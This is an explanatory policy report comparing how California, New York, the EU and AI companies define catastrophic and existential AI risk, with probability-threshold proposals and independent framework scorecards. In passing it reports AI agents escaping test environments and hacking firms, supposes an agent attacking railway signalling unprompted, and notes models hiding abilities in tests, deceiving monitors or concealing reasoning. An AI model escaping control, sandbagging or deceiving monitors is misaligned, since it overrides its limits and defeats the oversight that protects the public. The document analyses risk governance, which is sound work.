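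Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties also fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York may still become stricter than California in practice, because its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the act. The original bill, as Hochul signed it, also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

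### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from how widely people use a model, or from the model's actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

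The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, describes one way to do so. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter described the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the law in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the act.

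Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose.

The code describes loss of control in almost the same words as the document OpenAI wrote to comply with it. The possible sources include deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The description does not mention human extinction or survival. It also does not require a death toll or a single incident, so it can include a gradual loss of control that California's definition might miss.

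For each risk, a company must write its own tiers, which resemble capability thresholds. OpenAI's document for regulators, for example, has three tiers. The company must also write acceptance criteria for determining whether the remaining risk at each tier is low enough.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define measurable capability tiers before they assess a model. A company therefore cannot easily relax its standard before a profitable release. But each company chooses its own standard, so one with a high tolerance for risk can set lenient criteria from the start.

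The code constrains a company's decision to proceed with a model more than California's SB 53 does. Under the code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company must judge whether the risks are acceptable and decide on that basis whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it makes such decisions and to follow its description. The code also calls for state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

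The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from company test environments and hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Euronews reported on the case in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies by December and could open formal investigations that month.

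Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption excludes such tests. This matters for loss of control because a dangerous model might escape before its developer offers it to customers. The code's safeguards are meant to apply throughout a model's life, but a broad research exemption could leave the Commission unable to enforce them before release, when an escape may be most likely.

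### One incident under three legal definitions

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to test the security of its own network. Without instructions from anyone, the agent instead breaks into a railway's signalling system. Two trains collide, killing 60 people and causing $400 million in damage. Assume that nobody else is seriously injured and that all three jurisdictions' laws apply.

| Definition | Would the harm qualify? | Reason |
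|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | More than 50 people died in a single incident, and the model carried out a cyberattack without human oversight |
| New York, as passed in 2025 | No | Both the deaths and the damage are too low |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | Probably | The definition appears to follow California's |
| European Union | No fixed figure | The incident involves cyber offence and possibly loss of control, but the developer's own criteria determine what risk was acceptable |

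The damage falls short of the $500 million threshold in SB 1047, so the result under that bill would have depended on whether 60 deaths count as mass casualties, which is debatable.

Small changes to the scenario would alter the result in California. If a hacker had directed the agent throughout, the attack would probably not fit any of the three pathways. If the agent had caused six separate accidents with ten deaths each, the developer could argue that none was large enough to qualify, because SB 53 refers only to a single incident. SB 1047, by contrast, expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks".

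The consequences also differ. In California, the developer would have to report the collision, but it would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it had followed its framework and met its other duties. In the EU, the Commission could examine whether the developer had properly assessed and reduced the risk beforehand, and could restrict the model while the developer fixed the problem.

### A possible federal standard

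Several bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in 2026, and Anthropic circulated a draft of its own. A federal law could displace California's definition, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least equivalent.

Some advocates of regulation do not want Congress simply to copy California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that the law is a first step and holds companies to their own commitments, but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". A federal law could use the same figure of 50 casualties and still be much stronger or weaker than SB 53, depending on what it required companies to do about the risk.

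From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures in that definition may last for some time if Congress does not act.

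## Proposals to limit the probability of a catastrophe

California's definition of catastrophic risk specifies a number of casualties, but not the probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not specify that probability either. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and dangerous cargo commonly limit both casualties and their probability, and several groups of researchers want AI developers or governments to do the same.

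Koessler and colleagues argued for these risk thresholds in 2024. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) then described how a company could apply one. Most of that team works at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. The idea is conventional outside AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that international safety guidance defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm to people, and that AI companies' new safety practices often depart from established methods.

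### How regulators limit large accidents

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear and electrical engineer, was a pioneer in estimating accident probabilities. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Starr believed that decisions about acceptable risk should reflect public attitudes and values, and he distinguished individual from societal risk. Today, individual risk means the yearly chance that a particular person dies, and societal risk means the chance of a single event that kills many people.

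Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators set the limit for individual risk at one in a million a year. Limits for societal risk vary much more. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, UK rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the unacceptable level at one in a billion, which is 100,000 times as strict as the UK limit.

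Many industries have two limits of this kind. If a risk falls between them, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, the operator keeps adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Regulators have mostly copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some have looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, and a few have compared costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators, for example, used airline revenues to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for a given risk of death. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because company revenues may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

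### From a tolerated risk to a test

A company could estimate the risk of releasing a model and compare it directly with a limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from the limit. To do this, the company would map the ways its model could contribute to harm and identify the abilities that would push the risk over the limit.

Campos and colleagues propose tying safeguard requirements to measurements of risk. Their method pairs a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, with a "key control indicator", such as how often the safeguards stop an attack. Whenever the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding value.

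Suppose a company tolerates a 1% yearly chance that its model contributes to a successful attack on a power grid. Its safeguards must then remove 80% of the risk from a model that would create a 5% chance without them, and 95% from a successor that would create a 20% chance. Campos and colleagues would have the company pause development if its safeguards fell short. They also note that few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so a company may have to limit its models' abilities instead.

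Ordinary benchmark scores aren't tied to a particular amount of harm. To connect test scores with real attacks, an AI company could survey experts over several rounds. The experts might decide which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The AI company would then use those tasks as its test.

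Campos and colleagues give a sample limit, meant only to show the format, of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. As a real limit it would be lenient, since a 10% yearly chance means a 65% chance of at least one such event in ten years.

A company that sets its limit in advance can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it then has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can adjust the total to get a particular result. They also want regulators to check the estimates, which would take considerable expertise.

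### A rule for accidents of every size

Regulators often draw societal risk limits as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths on one axis and the tolerated frequency on the other. A simple formula for such a line is:

F(N) = C / N^a

F(N) is the tolerated yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people. C sets the overall strictness, and a determines how quickly the tolerated frequency falls as the death toll rises. An event ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare if a is 1, and 100 times as rare if a is 2.

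For example, the UK's upper limit for dangerous cargo is 1 in 10,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, although its regulators never meant it to apply to extinction. If a is 1, then C is 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.1. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the tolerated frequency of extinction is 0.1 divided by 8.2 billion, or about 1.2 in 100 billion a year. That is an average of once in 82 billion years, about six times the age of the universe.

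Other starting points give even lower figures:

| Limit for 1,000 deaths, per year | Tolerated yearly chance of extinction if a = 1 | If a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (UK cargo, upper limit) | 1.2 in 10^11 | 1.5 in 10^18 |
| 1 in a million (UK cargo, lower limit) | 1.2 in 10^13 | 1.5 in 10^20 |
| 1 in a billion (Swiss installations, upper limit) | 1.2 in 10^16 | 1.5 in 10^23 |

The Dutch nuclear regulator sets *a* to 2 because it is especially averse to large accidents. It tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a 1 in 1 billion chance of one that kills 1,000. Extrapolating these limits to human extinction gives the smallest figure in the table.

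A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would meet the usual limit for individual risk, because each person's chance of dying from this cause would be one in a million. But it would mean 8,200 expected deaths a year, and it is about 82,000 times the 1.2 in 100 billion that the UK line would allow. The individual limit does not reflect this excess because it treats 8,200 separate deaths each year the same as a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies at once.

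The choice of *a* is partly moral. If *a* is 1, the rule treats extinction as 8.2 million times as bad as an accident that kills 1,000 people, and gives no extra weight to the people who would never be born. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the difficult judgements that setting a limit requires.

A limit also needs a defined scope. US aerospace regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. AI regulators would have to decide whether a limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry. If 12 companies equally shared the limit of 1.2 in 100 billion, each could contribute a chance of about one in a trillion.

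Several models may be more dangerous together than any of them is alone. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, warns that each model in a group could remain below a company's threshold while the group exceeds it. For instance, an attacker might use one model for a step that another refuses to help with.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company might count only the risk its model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose or will soon pose. Every company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so. OpenAI's clause on comparable models from rivals raises the same concern.

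### Whether a casualty figure already covers extinction

A separate limit for extinction could still be useful when a framework or law already covers any event with more than 50 deaths. That threshold includes extinction, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise defines existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. But the threshold applies equally to 51 deaths and 8.2 billion, so a company need not have stronger safeguards against extinction.

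With a set to 1, the UK line tolerates events with more than 50 deaths at a frequency of about 1 in 500 a year. A company that met this limit would also keep the yearly chance of extinction below 1 in 500, since extinction is one of these events. But 1 in 500 is about 160 million times the chance of extinction that the same line tolerates.

The company could close that gap by applying the frequency limit for extinction to every event that kills more than 50 people. Few large industries could meet this standard, because they would have to prevent almost every serious accident for billions of years. Setting different limits for different death tolls is more practical.

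A casualty figure without a stated probability does not set even the weaker limit of 1 in 500. OpenAI and Anthropic partly make up for this by setting higher capability thresholds for new pathogens than for known ones, but these thresholds do not specify how much more certain the companies should be when a pathogen could kill everyone.

A line would also make the exact casualty figure less important. Kasirzadeh argues that nobody has rigorously justified the figures that define a catastrophe, and that a company could press for a higher one to escape stricter rules. A single cut-off of 1,000 deaths would exclude an event that killed 900 people, whereas a line would include it and specify how rare it must be.

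Someone would still have to choose C and a. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. think regulators should do this, because the public bears the risk and companies have an interest in a lenient limit. Until regulators act, both want companies to state their own limits.

### Published estimates

Researchers have begun to publish numerical estimates of AI risks, including one for cybercrime by Anterola and colleagues in July 2026. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. They then estimated how public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would change the number of attacks and the share that succeed. They found that this access would add about $68 billion in estimated harm a year.

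The reference level for comparison is $1 billion, taken from the laws in California and New York. To stay below that level, a company would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows, for example by vetting users and blocking dangerous requests.

The $68 billion figure depends on inputs that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves, and is not a forecast. The cost of cybercrime without AI could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the figure leaves out the ways AI helps defenders. The researchers are confident only that public access to such an AI model would cause more than $1 billion in harm, which holds across that whole range. Even if AI defences cancelled out all the added harm from phishing and other low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain.

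Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the law is loose. California's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is the total for a year of mostly small crimes. The same total could come from a million thefts or a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, so expected harm cannot replace a rule that treats events of different sizes separately.

Estimates of existential risk are much less systematic. PC Gamer reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton and safety calculations made before the first atomic bomb test. Tegmark calculated a 90% chance that such a system could threaten humanity.

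That number is hard to compare with an industrial limit because it is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and it is not a yearly frequency or an estimate for a particular model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that such estimates, often called "p(doom)", are subjective and have no standard method. Some people include only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human power.

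### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Companies do not publish such probabilities in their frameworks. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer regard this as a sign of overconfidence. They examined documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, but they wrote it in their own names.

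These proposals begin with the worst case, which for frontier AI research is human extinction. A sufficiently capable system could also interfere with the tests meant to reveal the danger. By comparison, engineers know roughly how many people a bridge collapse could kill. AI developers should therefore meet a higher standard than bridge builders, but they are worse than mature industries at estimating their risks and deciding when to stop.

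A typical framework lists and prepares for the dangers its developer can foresee. Collman and colleagues argue that the developer implicitly treats every other danger as small enough to ignore. Their clearest example is Anthropic, which acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them because it did not understand the risk well enough. In the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had evaluated every substantial threat, but its poor understanding of persuasion was not evidence that the risk was small.

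Small omissions can also add up. Suppose a company leaves out 20 independent dangers because each has only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is almost 10%, and a company that assesses its risks one at a time might miss this combined risk.

Collman and colleagues make a similar point about tests. If a model fails a dangerous task, its testers may have used the wrong method, or the model may have hidden its ability. They found that none of the five companies adequately allowed for such missed warnings. They want each company to publish:

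- the total risk it expects to create, including from dangers it has not identified
- how reliable its safeguards are
- how often its tests miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm
- how much residual risk it would accept
- how it arrived at these numbers

The essay's strongest argument is about total risk. A company cannot show that its safeguards are sufficient if it considers only the dangers it has listed. The charge of overconfidence is less certain, because a company may leave out a number when it has no idea what it should be. But if the company goes ahead anyway, the public bears the same risk whether the company was overconfident or unsure.

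Collman and colleagues also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. Readers can reject that view and still accept the criticism of the frameworks, because even a 1% chance of extinction would call for an explanation.

All five companies have since replaced the documents the essay examined. Meta and Anthropic now make some allowance for dangers they may have missed, but neither company's framework sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

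### Whether these probabilities can be measured

A developer could object that nobody knows how to calculate the numbers Collman and colleagues want. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method, although companies are supposed to use "state of the art" methods under the EU's code of practice. Most research on catastrophic AI risks still describes scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

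Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of disasters they had rarely or never seen. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study did this by breaking a catastrophic failure into smaller events and combining their probabilities. For example, if two pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million uses. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times, so they can estimate the probability of a rare accident without waiting for one to happen.

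AI models do not have parts like these. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Safeguards may not fail independently either. A model that learned to deceive one monitor might deceive a second in the same way, so multiplying the two failure rates would greatly overstate the system's safety.

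A different weakness of misuse estimates is that they will be too low if the assessor overlooks one of the ways an attacker could complete a step, as Anterola and colleagues point out for biological weapons. For example, an attacker might make a pathogen from synthetic DNA or take a sample from nature. If each route has a 30% chance of success and they are independent, an attacker who tries both has a 51% chance.

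Jackson and colleagues discuss a partial solution called a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the chance of each event depends on the events before it. Assessors can update the network when they get new test results or learn of an incident. They still need experts to supply many of the probabilities, and well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get.

A company can give a range for extinction risk even though these problems make a precise estimate unrealistic. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each risk in broad bands, which often differ by a factor of ten, and to record their evidence and assumptions. Their severity scale has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, so assessors do not have to put 51 deaths and extinction in the same class.

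### Testable thresholds and false precision

Capability thresholds have a practical advantage because evaluators can test models against them today. Anterola and colleagues propose one based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model crosses the threshold if, with a fixed amount of computing effort, it completes the whole attack often enough to rule out a success rate of zero. No model released before April 2026 had done this. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

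This threshold marks a clear change in what models can do, so it would still make sense if the $68 billion estimate were badly wrong. Developers and regulators could use the threshold without first agreeing on the cost of cybercrime.

But test results are uncertain too. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, and models do better when they can use more computation. Tests also cannot show how much ability is too much. Whoever sets a threshold has to judge how much harm the ability might lead to, and a stated risk limit would let others check that judgement.

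The last reply is that numbers can mislead by looking more exact than they are. This is a serious problem for estimates of extinction risk, which may depend almost entirely on an assumption about very large disasters. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which combines written scenarios with estimates of losses, uses an exponential distribution in its simplest case, so the probability of a loss falls very quickly as its size grows. If the average disaster kills 1,000 people, the chance under this distribution that a given disaster kills at least 100,000 is about 4 in 10^44. If disasters instead followed the line with *a* set to 1, starting at 1,000 deaths, the chance would be 1 in 100. There is no record of AI catastrophes to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

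In a comparison of methods, Wisakanto and colleagues rate probabilistic risk assessment highly on most points but low on enforcing objectivity. A company could choose convenient assumptions and present the result as scientific, so outside reviewers would have to examine the assumptions as well as the final figure.

A word such as "low" is no more objective than a number, and it is harder to challenge. Collman and colleagues accept that critics would attack a company's published estimates, and consider this one of the main reasons to publish them. They add that even a rough guess is informative, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

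Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range. They recommend a margin of safety and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". A broad range can still be enough for a decision. If assessors put the yearly chance of extinction from a project between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, even the lowest figure is more than 8,000 times the 1.2 in 100 billion that the UK cargo line would allow.

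The project could not go ahead under that limit, and a more precise estimate within the range would not change that. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should consider AI's potential benefits when they set a limit, and a government might decide that those benefits justify a looser one. It would then have to state publicly what chance of human extinction it was willing to accept.

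## Independent comparisons of the frameworks

Of the six company documents in this table, only Anthropic's mentions existential threats. The entries describe each document as of the start of December 2026.

| Framework or law | Extinction or existential risk named? | Harm definition | Own threshold for loss of control? | What crossing a threshold triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
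| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No (a 2023 footnote named existential risk) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt until safeguards are specified | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Yes, mostly exploratory | No deployment until the remaining risk is acceptable | As above |
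| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, in a footnote | No figure | Partly, for models capable of sabotage | Planned safeguards; required delays only for automated research, in two scenarios | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | No | "Severe", undefined | Only at the lower, tracked level | A safety case before general release | An unnamed governance function |
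| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | No | Eight outcomes, no death toll | Yes | Release or further development only with safeguards | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | No | No figure | None published | Deployment only if risks are "acceptable" | Nobody named in the August 2025 version |
| California, SB 53 | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | No, but evading control is one of three pathways to the harm | The developer's own rules | Developer; the state can sue |
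| New York, RAISE Act | Not in the harm definition | Presumably California's | Presumably as in California | The developer's own rules, from January 2027 | Developer |
| European Union, AI Act and code | Not in the description of loss of control | No figure | Yes, but each company writes its own | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Developer; the Commission can restrict the model |

Each company's framework lacks something that another's has. For instance, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the only one that requires a halt, but it has no threshold for loss of control.

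SaferAI, METR and the Future of Life Institute have compared the frameworks in more detail. SaferAI and METR read versions from 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since replaced theirs. The institute used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

### How SaferAI scored 12 frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria come from a method that Campos and colleagues adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Both groups are mostly from SaferAI.

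The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Each of the four areas counts for a quarter of the total, and the more important criteria within each area carry more weight. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked the results for consistency.

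Anthropic came first with 34%, the average of its scores in the four areas (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These percentages measure how much of a deliberately demanding standard each company has written down, not how much risk its framework removes. The demanding standard does not fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

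Even that imaginary company would score only 39% on risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues looked for a risk threshold, which they call a "risk tolerance". None of the 12 companies had one that combined severity with probability. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

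Some of these scores are generous. One criterion accepted a risk tolerance described in words, and Meta earned 75% on it for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI earned 50% for its figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both statements define harm but set no limit on its probability. A framework could also earn this credit without considering extinction.

Companies did better at describing capability thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% for describing thresholds in words, but eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds. Companies also did relatively well on security. G42 scored 90% for describing the thieves its protections must stop, and Google DeepMind earned credit for using RAND's security levels.

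SaferAI gave no company more than 10% for setting numerical limits on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail. Those scores are hard to reconcile with xAI's old limit, which allowed its model to answer at most one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. SaferAI may have treated that limit as a measure of the model's risk rather than of its safeguards, but it is still a numerical limit on failed refusals.

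### What a score can show about conduct

A high score means that a company has made detailed promises, but not that the promises are good or that the company keeps them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn credit for setting a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks expertise.

They give xAI as an example of a company whose conduct fell short of its promises. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Grok 4's cyber abilities also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August 2025.

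A company can also behave better than its framework requires. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release even though its policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so a score based only on the policy would not have reflected that decision.

The scores are more useful for showing which commitments outsiders can hold a company to. California's fines give companies a reason to promise less, but public scores make vague promises more embarrassing.

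Small differences in the scores mean little, because slightly different judgements on a few criteria could reverse the order of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but G42's ranking still deserves less weight.

### How many companies said they would stop

METR's December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the same 12 companies as SaferAI's study. METR recorded which elements each framework contained but did not grade them.

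| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A policy for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

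The eight companies with conditions for halting development were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. As METR generally describes these conditions, a company would stop development if a model acquired a dangerous ability before the necessary safeguards were ready. None of METR's nine elements concerns extinction, so a framework could include all of them without mentioning it.

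The conditions were weaker than the count of eight suggests. SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting development. OpenAI promised to halt at its Critical level but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. Meta promised to stop only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

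xAI also received 50% from SaferAI, although METR did not count it among the eight. METR's decision seems the better one, because xAI had written only that it "may" shut down a running system, which would not stop it from developing the next one.

The disagreement over Google DeepMind is more serious. METR credited version 3.0 of its framework with a condition for halting development, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no commitment to pause deployment or development in versions 3.0 or 3.1. According to the index, Google wrote in version 1.0 that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development if necessary, and in version 2.0 that its response "may involve" doing so. The current text supports the institute's finding because it never requires Google to stop development.

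METR's count is also out of date for Anthropic and Meta, which both rewrote their conditions in 2026.

### Why the highest grade for existential safety was a D+

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. One of the six areas they graded was existential safety, which has four indicators:

- whether the company has a credible public strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
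- whether it monitors and controls its models when its own staff use them
- how much research it publishes on extreme risks
- how much it helps outside safety researchers, for example with funding or access to models

Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek each received an F. The institute wrote that no company exceeds a C-, but the highest grade on its scorecard is D+.

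On the panel's scale, a D means vague or incomplete plans for controlling AI, and an A would require "quantitative safeguards". Among the nine companies, the institute found no public plan that quantifies the risk of losing control. SaferAI similarly found that no company combines severity and probability in a risk tolerance.

The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outsiders. By the institute's count, Anthropic had published 46 relevant pieces of safety research since 2023, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba four. The other four companies had published none. Several reviewers thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger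 "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Another reviewer criticised companies for relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". Detection alone does not prevent harm, but a company that finds a dangerous aim before release can still withhold the model. Detection helps only if the company has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result, and a safety framework is meant to set out that response.

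OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. A model that could escape control might therefore have had its best chance to do so before those tests ended.

The institute collected the companies' published survey answers before the panel began its work, so they are not replies to the grades. Z.ai said it had an internal strategy for existential risk but no public one. OpenAI said it had accidentally trained some released models on their chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

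The grades are expert opinions, and the institute published only their averages. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all graded every area. Some were already worried about extinction. One of them, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. The institute also campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. A more optimistic panel might have graded the companies' research more generously, but it would still have found that no company had a numerical safety plan.

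The Independent reported that no company scored above a D on existential risk in the previous edition, from December 2025. The best grade has since risen only to D+, which may not reflect real improvement because the panel gained a new member between the two editions.

### Where the comparisons agree and clash

| Company | SaferAI: overall score | METR: condition for halting development | Index: safety framework | Index: existential safety |
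|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | C- | F |
| xAI | 16% | No | D | F |

SaferAI and the institute's panel both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent assessments would provide, because the institute assessed the frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. Anthropic's lead in SaferAI's study comes largely from governance, while OpenAI scored higher on risk analysis (28% to Anthropic's 21%).

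The comparisons disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta credit for explicit threat scenarios and marked Google down for wording that left it discretion. Assessments that also consider research and model cards rate Google higher, with AI Lab Watch giving it 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's result is more useful for judging what a company has promised, while the broader assessments are a better guide to its wider safety work.

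All three comparisons support the view that companies prepare more for misuse than for loss of control. METR lists biological threats among the risks in 11 of the 12 frameworks and cyberattacks in at least ten. Only four frameworks, those of Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI, list loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication. Microsoft's framework has a similar category, "advanced autonomy".

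Most misuse thresholds describe the attacker and the kind of help in some detail but rely on words such as "meaningful" to specify how much help is too much. Magic's framework is an exception, since one of its tests for cyberattacks is whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Some of the clearest numbers are in the thresholds for automated AI research, where OpenAI refers to a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic to a doubling.

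Loss of control is also less neglected than it was in 2025. Meta has since classified it as a catastrophic outcome, and OpenAI has described three tiers of it for regulators. The frameworks are weaker on safeguards against loss of control than on describing it. The median score SaferAI gave for these safeguards was 6%, and most companies described research they hoped to do.

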